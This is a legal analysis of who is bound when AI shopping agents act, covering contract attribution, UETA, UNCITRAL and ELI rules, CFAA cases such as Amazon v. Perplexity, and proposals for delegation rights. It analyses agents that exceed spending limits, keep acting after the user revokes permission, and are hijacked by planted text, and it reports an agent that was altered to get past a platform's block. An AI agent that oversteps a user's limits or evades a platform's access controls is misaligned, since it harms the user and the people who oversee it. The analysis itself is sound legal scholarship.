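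A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. A user who finds out about the subscription and keeps drinking the coffee may lose her right to object.

### Why a program can't be a legal agent

The Restatement rejects the agency model for software. Under section 1.04, comment e, only a person can be a principal or an agent, and a person in this sense must be able to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. The comment states, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." If a program malfunctions, the legal consequences are the same as for any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated the malfunction.

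One reason for this is practical. If a human representative exceeds her authority and the principal isn't bound, the seller can generally recover from the representative, because she implicitly promised that she had authority to make the deal. Software has no money and can't appear in court, so a seller who lost a sale because a software agent exceeded its authority would have no claim against the agent.

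The agent provider, however, is a legal person, and it could be the user's legal agent with the software as its instrument. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood warn providers that this role brings fiduciary duties of loyalty and care toward the customer. FKKS describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that a supplier of screening software was an agent of the employers who used it. The case doesn't decide whether a shopper owes a shop money, but it shows that courts can consider whether the company, rather than the program, is the legal agent.

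Courts and tribunals have been reluctant to treat software as responsible for its own acts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible when its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Because the airline ran the chatbot on its own website, the decision offers little guidance on software that a customer uses to buy from a shop. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has described a shopping agent as a tool, but in a dispute about access to computers rather than contract.

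### The US statutes

US electronic contracting law largely follows the tool model. Its main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws published in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates an action or responds to electronic records without review by an individual.

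- Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person." Anyone can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. The effect of the record then depends on the circumstances in which it came about, any agreement between the parties and other law.
- Section 14 allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

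The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) has a similar rule in 15 U.S.C. 7001(h). A court may not deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, so long as the agent's action "is legally attributable to the person to be bound." E-SIGN doesn't define when an agent's action is attributable to a person.

UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, attribute its actions to its user, and state that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. One of their examples is a computer programmed to order goods when it receives inventory information within certain parameters. Telling an agent to "restock the office coffee" is nearly the same, except that in the comments' example a person has specified in advance when to order and what. The drafters foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically,"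 and expected courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

A user whose agent broke her spending limit could therefore argue that the order wasn't her act. UETA leaves the rules of attribution to other law, so she can make this argument, but it is weak if she chose the software and started it. It is stronger if she had already withdrawn the permission.

### Whether the error rule helps the user

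Section 10(2) of UETA lets an individual avoid the effect of an error in an automated transaction if the other side's electronic agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, she must promptly notify the other party that she didn't intend to be bound and take reasonable steps to return what she received. She must also not have used or benefited from it. A shop can't exclude this right in its terms.

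The provision covers a slip that a person makes while dealing with the other side's software, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website. Its wording doesn't support Stern and Greenwood's reading, which would let customers reverse purchases when their own shopping agent made the mistake and gave them no way to correct it. The official comments limit the provision to human error and leave errors by an electronic agent to the other rules in section 10.

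A user's lawyer could also argue that if the agent is only a tool, its errors are the user's errors, and the shop's checkout software is the electronic agent of another person. A court could accept this, because official comments aren't binding. But section 10 distinguishes individuals from electronic agents, which weighs against the argument. The argument would often fail anyway, because a confirmation screen counts as an opportunity to correct an error. Most online shops show one before payment, and the agent will have clicked through it.

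Section 10(1) may be more useful because it also covers machine errors. It applies when buyer and seller have agreed on a security procedure for catching altered or mistaken orders, and only one of them follows it. The party that followed the procedure can avoid the erroneous record if the other would have caught the problem by following it too. In an official example, a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer system changes the number to 1,000. Case 2, the broken limit, is similar. A signed spending limit, like those in AP2, could arguably be a security procedure. If the shop had agreed to check orders against the limit and didn't, the user would have a good argument for avoiding the $480 order.

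Everything else falls under section 10(3), which applies the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the US rule for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption on which she made the contract and have a material effect that hurts her, and she must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other party must have had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

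In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. A French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake. But if the agent adds a note that the guest is coming for the annual cryptocurrency conference in Paris, Texas, the hotel has evidence of the mistake in its own reservation system. The customer still has to show that she didn't take on the risk of such errors by using an agent. A court can place that risk on someone who knew that her knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway, so a provider's general warning about mistakes could weaken her case.

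### Unexpected actions under the UN model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. In the guide published with the text, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will.

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose." Nobody can deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. Other rules govern the legal consequences of attribution.

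The guide lists factors for deciding who used the system, including who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user doesn't have to know about each step. Earlier UNCITRAL texts assumed that a party, or someone acting for it, programmed or operated the software. The guide also covers systems run by outside companies, over which the parties have little control. Other law governs a user's claim against such a company.

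Article 8 then limits what the other party can do with an attributed action. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party may not rely on it if two conditions are both met:

1. The party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she didn't expect it.

The article covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and software that works as designed but produces an unexpected result. It is optional because some people involved in drafting it thought existing law was enough and a special rule might interfere with it. Countries that leave it out will apply their own law of mistake.

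The $480 order in Case 2 easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because Article 8 shifts the loss only when something revealed the error, and $480 is an ordinary price for a year's coffee.

### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

In 2020, the Singapore Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v B2C2*, in which the central problem was how to determine what a company "knew" when its software made the deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had largely designed. When the exchange had too few orders for the software to calculate a market price, it used a fallback price Boonen had included. It would then offer to sell the currency ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate.

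In April 2017, the exchange Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that supplied many of its orders, which left few orders on the exchange. Quoine's software then automatically closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money. It bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

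Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it, but no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The majority held that with deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, a court should examine the programmer's state of mind from the time of writing the program until the contract. The court therefore had to decide whether Boonen, the programmer, knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price and meant to take advantage of that. The judges found that he had set the price to protect B2C2 and had not foreseen what happened. They also held that the buyers' mistake concerned how the exchange worked, not a term of the contract, and the trades stood.

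Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

The majority's test suits a program in which someone wrote the number that caused the problem, but nobody writes "buy the annual plan for $480" into a language model. Training shapes how the model responds to millions of possible requests, and the same instruction can lead to different orders on different days. The engineers who trained it had no beliefs about this office's coffee. The user did, but isn't a programmer.

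The test also depends on what the party that wasn't mistaken knew, which in the coffee cases is the shop. If the shop uses ordinary checkout software, its programmer had no reason to think that people buy annual subscriptions only by mistake, so the user loses. The result is stranger if the shop uses a language model as its sales agent. Suppose the user's agent writes to it, "My user's limit is $50, but I'll take the annual plan," and no employee reads the message. Under the programmer test, the shop did not know about the limit, even though its own system had received the message. If a human sales clerk had read it, agency law would normally treat the clerk's knowledge as the shop's. Mance's approach and UNCITRAL's Article 8 handle this better, because a court can ask what the shop should have concluded from the information it received.

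### What scholars would change

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards of behavior. This avoids having to work out what a programmer was thinking. Nobody should owe less care because software has replaced an employee. Their main examples are defamation and copyright, but the reasoning also applies to contracts. A shop that replaces its clerks with software shouldn't be able to ignore what a clerk would have noticed.

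Samir Chopra and Laurence White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) proposes applying the rules of actual and apparent authority to the software itself. Chopra and White think the tool model is too hard on users, who would have to honor whatever their software did, however odd. A program wouldn't need to be a legal person for this to work, since Roman slaves had no legal personality and could still make contracts for their masters.

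Chopra and White distinguish errors of specification, where the user's own rules were careless, from malfunctions and from errors of induction, where software wrongly generalizes about what its user would accept. Reading "restock" as "subscribe for a year" looks like an error of induction. Under their approach, the user could escape the contract if the shop should have realized that she wouldn't have agreed. But a seller whose contract fails can't recover from the software, which is the same problem behind the Restatement's rule. Their proposal would work better if the provider had to guarantee its agent's authority.

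Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law mainly to diagnose problems. Like a human representative, a software agent may know more than its user, have wide discretion and serve someone else's interests. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people can't interpret. If he is right, courts can borrow the idea of limited authority without assuming that users can supervise an agent the way an employer supervises an employee who makes purchases.

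### The European Law Institute's rules for consumers

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent organization that proposes legal reforms, has written rules specifically for consumers' software agents, which it calls "digital assistants." ELI's members adopted the rules on April 15, 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), but they are proposals, not law.

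The European Law Institute's model rules separate the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from her contract with a business the assistant deals with. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarizes the main provisions. Article 6 requires suppliers to have the consumer confirm an act or give her a chance to object, though she may opt out. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and require the supplier to warn her if it learns of problematic trading partners. Article 22 limits the attribution of the assistant's acts to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, for example because of a malfunction.

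Article 22 appears to protect users more than UNCITRAL's Article 8 does, which also protects a seller who had no reason to suspect an error. At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether the rules are fair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also doubted that ELI's "tool" approach differs from agency theory, because the rules have agent-like features. That doubt seems right, because a tool whose acts bind its owner only when they could reasonably be expected has something very like limited authority.

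Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the legal certainty the rules offer but warned that some of their obligations could hold back innovation. In *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, Twigg-Flesner (2025), who helped write the rules, recommends them as a template for the UK.

Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* argues that existing European law is closer to the agency model than US law is. The software is a technical means of expressing someone's will, but it binds the user only if it acts under authority enforceable against third parties. The seller must also follow the rules for online contracts, such as those requiring advance information and a chance to correct the order.

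EU consumers can also generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, whether or not the agent's act is attributed to them. Exceptions include hotel bookings for specific dates. The European Commission proposed further consumer rules, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the act would protect people who use AI agents.

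An office that buys coffee as a business usually lacks these consumer rights, so its contract with the shop matters more. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms that two companies could adopt without waiting for legislation. The draft defines an "unexpected outcome" in three ways: an act outside the limits in the contract between the companies, an act that the parties couldn't reasonably expect, or an act that departs from the limits or objectives the user set. The parties can agree that such an act doesn't bind the user, or that it binds her unless she promptly notifies the other side.

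The choice of definition could decide Case 2. If an outcome is unexpected when it departs from the user's own settings, a $480 order placed despite a $50 limit qualifies. If it must depart from the contract between office and shop, the order qualifies only if that contract includes the $50 limit or something like it.

### What the shop knew in the coffee cases

Suppose the shop received what looked like an ordinary order from a logged-in customer and had agreed nothing special with her. The likely answers are these:

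| | Tool model | Agency model | UNCITRAL, with Article 8 | ELI Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (vague instruction) | Bound | Probably bound | Bound | Arguable |
| Case 2 (broken limit) | Bound | Probably bound | Bound | Probably not bound |
| Case 4 (late revocation, shop not told) | Probably bound | Probably bound | Arguable | Probably not bound |

The agency answers are only probable because apparent authority is an awkward fit for an agent the shop can't see. The shop believes that the customer is ordering, not that an agent has authority to order. A court could instead apply estoppel, which can stop someone from denying a transaction if she carelessly led another person to believe it was hers. Under the Restatement, the other person must also have changed position because of that belief. A user may therefore avoid being bound if she complains before the shop has packed anything,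 but may not if she waits until after three deliveries.

In Case 1, even a shop that recognizes the agent has little reason to doubt the order, because offices buy coffee by subscription. The shop would have reason for doubt if the agent passed on the user's exact words, or if the shop asked at checkout whether she wanted recurring deliveries and the agent replied that she had only said "restock." It is also uncertain whether she accepted the renewal terms. FKKS notes that it is unsettled whether a consumer receives notice of terms that only her agent has read. Under the tool model she probably does, just as if she had scrolled past them herself.

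Case 2 depends on whether the shop received the user's $50 limit. If the limit came in a token or a signed mandate, the shop could have known that $480 was too much. The shop then couldn't reasonably believe that the agent had authority, and UNCITRAL's Article 8 would prevent it from relying on the order. The law of mistake would probably help the user as well. Detecting that the customer was software wouldn't be enough, because the shop still wouldn't know what the user had told the agent.

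This could give shops a reason not to check for limits, because a shop that refuses to accept machine-readable limits can truthfully say it knew of none. Rules based on what a shop could reasonably be expected to have known weaken that incentive, especially once checking a limit becomes cheap and normal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that businesses accept only registered customer agents, compare each request with the customer's authority, and either refuse any request that exceeds it or refer it to her. South and colleagues likewise expect verifiable delegation to reduce the need for apparent authority. A small shop may not be able to afford such checks yet, and a court shouldn't treat it as careless for lacking them.

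In Case 4, the user ends the agent's actual authority by telling it to stop, but its apparent authority can last until the shop has reason to know that the user has withdrawn permission. If the user canceled the agent's token in the shop's own settings on Monday, the shop had reason to know from then on. It can't reasonably rely on the order the agent placed on Tuesday, even if its server failed to check for revocations.

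If she told only the agent, she has a weaker argument based on UNCITRAL's Article 7. The fallback rule attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and by Tuesday she was no longer using it to buy anything. The provider, which received her message and kept the agent running, looks more like the party in control. The shop can reply that she left the agent with her shop login and could have canceled its access herself. Neither the user, who tried to stop the purchase, nor the shop, which didn't know she had tried, is much to blame. If a court makes her pay the shop, it should leave her free to recover the $480 from the provider that ignored her message.

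## Whether a user's permission is enough if the platform objects

Some shops don't want orders from agents. A user has the right to log in to her account and buy coffee, but the account runs on the shop's computers, and the shop may have told the agent provider not to access them. If she permits the agent and the shop forbids it, a court may have to decide whether her permission is enough.

Many platforms restrict automated access in their terms of service. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists Amazon, eBay, LinkedIn, WhatsApp and The New York Times as examples, with clauses such as "no bots" or "no credential sharing." Ignoring such a clause is usually a breach of contract. Amazon went further and accused an agent provider of breaking an anti-hacking law.

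### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US federal law from 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company that sues on this ground has to show that the defendant:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
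2. did so without authorization or beyond the authorization it had,
3. thereby obtained information,
4. took it from a "protected" computer, and
5. caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Practically any computer on the internet counts as protected, so most disputes concern access and authorization.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that users' permission wasn't enough once Facebook had objected. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's accounts on several social networks. With its users' consent, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent their friends messages promoting itself. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but it switched to new ones and continued. The court compared this to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has thrown him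 out, the friend's permission doesn't entitle him to go back in. Power Ventures was liable under the CFAA because it continued after Facebook had expressly told it to stop. Breaking a website's terms doesn't by itself violate the CFAA.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because his login gave him those records. A person violates this part of the law only by entering an area of the computer that is off limits to them, so their reason for entering a permitted area doesn't matter. An agent that ignores a $50 limit, as in Case 2, isn't hacking the shop, because the user may open the checkout page however much she spends.

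A platform that objects to an agent can cite *Power Ventures*, which let Facebook shut out a company even though Facebook users had given it permission. The user can cite *Van Buren* in response and argue that the agent opened only pages she could open herself.

### How Amazon came to sue

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the Assistant shops. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant carries out these instructions in the browser, so the requests to Amazon come from the user's machine.

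The dispute began before Perplexity released Comet. According to the trade publication Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that in November 2024 another Perplexity tool, "Buy with Pro," placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to have its software send an identifying label, which would have let Amazon recognize the Assistant and block it. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it, according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

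Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a final warning on October 31, Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*, which accuses it of having "persistently refused to operate transparently." Amazon sued on November 4 under the CFAA and a similar California law. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), the complaint described a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick," and Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying."

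On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order meant to last while the case continued. She found the question close but thought Amazon would probably win, because Amazon had not authorized the access, whatever its customers had allowed. Perplexity appealed. Stays kept the order from ever taking effect, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*

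### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On August 4, three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the injunction without deciding whose permission counts. They concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers.

"Access" in the CFAA means entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Amazon replied that those servers were directing the Assistant through password-protected pages, so the Assistant's acts should count as Perplexity's. The court disagreed because, in its view, the user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not count as entering them.

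The Assistant itself could not be the intruder either. The CFAA punishes "whoever", meaning a person, accesses a computer without authorization, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." This resembles the tool model in contract law, although the court was interpreting only the computer statutes.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity's access was a crime, users who helped it get in might be criminals too. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that Amazon's reading of the law would also threaten journalists and researchers who use automated tools to investigate platforms.

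The court said *Power Ventures* was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. It found Comet closer to a browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than the extension, but it didn't connect Perplexity's servers to Amazon's either.

This distinction is easy to apply but hard to justify from the platform's side. Power Ventures and Perplexity both used their own servers to direct what happened in a customer's account, and the platform's reasons for objecting don't obviously depend on which machine forwarded the request. The California law also covers a person who causes access, which seems to describe a company whose servers guide the clicks. In the court's favor, someone who looks at pictures of your screen and tells you over the phone what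 to press hasn't logged in to your account, though the comparison is imperfect because Perplexity also supplied the software that does the pressing. Still, people need to be able to tell in advance what a criminal law prohibits. The digital rights group EFF, whose explanation of Comet the court praised, thinks the judges got both the law and the technology right.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left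 the ruling in place on September 10.

### What Amazon can still try

The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so the judges assessed Amazon's chances of winning on an early record. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists what they didn't decide: whether Perplexity had authorization, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, and whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one who accesses a site. *Power Ventures* therefore remains a legal risk for any provider whose own computers access a platform after the platform objects.

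The court also expressly left open tort claims, which seek compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract, and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be effective even when the CFAA doesn't prohibit the access. The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting data from public web pages wasn't access "without authorization" under the CFAA. But LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

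Amazon's customers agreed to its terms, but Amazon may find it harder to show that an agent provider did. If Perplexity managed Amazon accounts of its own, as Amazon alleges, those accounts may help show that the terms bind it. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity wrongfully encouraged customers to break their agreements. Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's physical property, such as a server. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court ordered a company to stop accessing eBay with software that generated about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. But California's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) because the unwanted emails in that case hadn't damaged or impaired Intel's computers. An agent placing one customer's order won't damage or impair Amazon's servers either, but a million agents might.

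On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract. According to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depended so much on how Comet works that new evidence about its design could also revive the hacking claim.

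Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent's access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed." Amazon could do this without going to court. It can refuse an agent's requests as long as it can recognize the agent, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't require it to allow access.

### The user becomes the person who acted

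The court cleared Perplexity by holding that the user accessed Amazon, which turned attention to the user's own possible liability. In a comment on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law at Santa Clara University, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users or sue them on other grounds. According to HaystackID, Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt expects that frustrated platforms could send users demand letters, much as the recording industry once pursued its own customers.

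A hacking claim against an ordinary customer looks weak. Amazon lets her see her own orders and use the checkout page, and under *Van Buren* a bad reason for doing so doesn't make it hacking. Her position would be worse if Amazon had closed her account or told her individually to stay away, and she then sent the agent back to the site. Even then, Amazon would have to connect $5,000 of losses to her.

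The terms of service are a bigger problem. She accepted them, and a clause against robots may cover her agent. A shop would rarely sue over a single order, because it could hardly prove much damage, but it can close her account without going to court. She would lose more than the coffee if the account also held her purchases and gift cards. Nikita Bier, head of product at X, has threatened to ban users who experiment with automated access.

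Goldman worries that if contracts can put legal barriers around websites, people will incur serious liability by accident unless they check their permission for every service they visit. He also sees the case for the platforms, since Amazon had clearly stated that it didn't want these agents, and server operators need the power to refuse hostile traffic. But he expects operators to claim more power than they should have.

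The risk now falls on the user, who is the least likely to know about it. Amazon had repeatedly warned Perplexity, while a customer who asked Comet to find coffee may never have heard of the dispute. Her consent to use the agent can't be informed if she doesn't know that she could lose her account. A provider that knows a platform objects should tell the user before its agent opens the site, and let her decide whether to go ahead.

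### Agents on remote computers

Muse and OpenAI's cloud browser send requests from their providers' computers, so those providers can't rely on the main fact that protected Perplexity. Cooley expects such agents to carry more legal risk.

Meta could answer that the user is still the one visiting the shop, using a machine that Meta lends her. In the *Cablevision* case (2008), which Goldman uses in his teaching, customers recorded television programs on equipment at a cable company. A federal appeals court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. The analogy is weaker for an agent because the cable customers chose what to record, while an agent may choose both the shop and the product.

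By contrast, in *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won on several grounds against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG helped by relaying their requests through its own internet addresses. He thinks courts will look more closely at what agent providers do, and that a provider will become the responsible party once it crosses a line that is not yet clear.

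If courts do treat remote agents more strictly than local ones, the law will favor the design that platforms find harder to detect. OpenAI's cloud browser, which signs its requests, would be legally riskier than software that runs on the user's own computer and looks like the user. Yet a shop has more reason to object to an agent passing as the user than to where the agent runs.

### Agents that choose where to go

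The August ruling describes a user who tells the Assistant to shop on Amazon. Suppose instead that she tells an agent in her own browser to keep the office stocked with coffee, and three weeks later it picks a shop and logs in to her account there. The CFAA requires intentional access, and she may not have known that the agent would visit that shop. By the court's reasoning, the provider didn't enter the shop's computers and the agent isn't a person, so it could follow that nobody intentionally accessed the shop. That is an acceptable result for a law against hacking, since nobody set out to break in, but it means the CFAA can't be used to decide who should answer for the visit.

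In Case 3, the hijack, the stranger who planted the text meant to misuse the account. The stranger never touched the user's browser, so "access" is again an awkward word, but a court would have much less reason to interpret the law in the stranger's favor.

Case 4 is harder for the provider to defend. If the user told the agent to stop on Monday and the provider's servers kept sending instructions on Tuesday, the provider can't easily argue that she was using a tool. It no longer has her permission, and if the shop bars agents, the provider doesn't have the shop's permission either.

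### The case for a right to delegate

Two papers from July 2026 argue that the law should protect a user's choice to send an agent. *Delegation Rights* defines such a right by four conditions:

- Revocable: the user can end the agent's access.
- Identity-preserving: she remains the account holder, and the agent acts as her representative.
- Scope-limited: the agent can do only what she could do herself and has allowed it to do.
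- Mode-specific: the right concerns how she uses the account, so it gives her no new powers over the platform.

The right wouldn't cover collecting data in bulk or defeating security checks, and the platform wouldn't have to build a special interface for agents.

*The Agentic Web* defends a similar principle on moral grounds, arguing that an agent acting for a user relies on the user's right of access, not one of its own. Similarly, a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority, so a hospital that ignored the relative would be ignoring the patient. *The Agentic Web* also compares an agent to a browser, arguing that a website shouldn't refuse customers for using software that clicks for them, just as it shouldn't refuse them for using Firefox.

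*Delegation Rights* adds an economic argument about hold-up, which occurs when one party can demand a share of the gains after others have paid for an investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adapting an agent to one store would cost its provider $5 million and create $12 million of value. The paper divides gains by the Shapley value, a game theory formula that gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join.

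If the store can veto the agent, the agent works only when users, the provider and the store all take part, so each gets $4 million. The provider would lose $1 million at that share, so it doesn't build the agent, even though the agent's value exceeds its cost by $7 million. If users instead have a protected right to delegate, and they and the provider could create $9 million even without the store's cooperation, their shares rise to $5.5 million each and the store's falls to $1 million. The provider then builds the agent.

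### What the platforms can say

The same arithmetic shows why a store might object. It pays for servers, fraud detection and customer service, and has less reason to improve them if its share of the gains falls from $4 million to $1 million. *Delegation Rights* also accepts that an unconditional right to delegate would leave agent providers with too little reason to invest in safety, because platforms and other people would bear some of the harm.

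Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison seems wrong for a single user, who is more like a customer sending an assistant to collect her dinner. But Meta offers the same assistant to millions of people, and a restaurant visited by that many assistants might reasonably want to know who is sending them.

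According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalized features of its shopping pages. *The Agentic Web* would test such complaints for proportionality. A restriction must serve a legitimate aim, be the mildest measure that achieves it, and not cause harms that outweigh its benefits. Amazon could solve the first problem by requiring agents to identify themselves, which is milder than a ban. Stored credentials are a serious concern for any platform that has to stop account theft, and Amazon has no obvious way to check Meta's assurance that Muse can't see the passwords. With an access token, Muse wouldn't need the passwords, but only Amazon can offer one. Bypassing personalized features is a poor reason to exclude an agent, since customers who shop for themselves are free to ignore recommendations.

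Platforms may also lose advertising income, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest coffee skips the sponsored brands above it. *The Agentic Web* argues that people may lawfully use ad blockers, so this loss is probably not a good enough reason for a ban. That argument is fairly convincing for a shop, which still profits from the sale, but a newspaper that depends on advertising may earn nothing from an agent's visit. *The Agentic Web* also accepts that platforms may restrict agents to cover real costs. Some platforms report that an agent answering a single question can generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor.

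Platforms can also argue that since they may forbid a customer to lend her account to a friend, they should be able to forbid software too. *The Agentic Web* answers that the friend gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, while an agent isn't a lost customer. This is a good answer for a newspaper subscription, but a shopping account is free. A shop that bars friends is more likely worried about security, and software can be a security risk as well. An agent's provider may also profit from what the agent sees. The paper would treat collecting training data during an errand as exceeding the user's permission, but a shop can't easily detect this collection.

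These arguments rest on the claim that a platform owns its computers and need not share them. US competition law largely supports this. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court recognized no general duty to help competitors, and *The Agentic Web* concedes that its proposals would require new law. The paper notes that the law has long protected screen readers, which, like agents, come between a user and a website. The ownership claim is less persuasive when the platform has its own reasons to keep rivals away. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon was trying to stifle AI competitors, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

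### Access in return for identification

Both sides have reason to want agents to identify themselves, but an agent that does so is easier to block. Perplexity refused to label Comet's requests, which made them harder to block, and that may have been its reason. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI. As long as agents are blocked for identifying themselves, providers will be tempted to make their software look human.

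*Delegation Rights* proposes a bargain called certified delegation. An agent would have to show that the user has authorized it and can revoke that authorization, that others can audit its actions, and that it limits its traffic and the data it collects. The platform could not then refuse the agent merely for being software, but could still block uncertified agents. According to the paper, the case for delegation is stronger in shopping than in closed messaging services, where an agent also reads what other people wrote.

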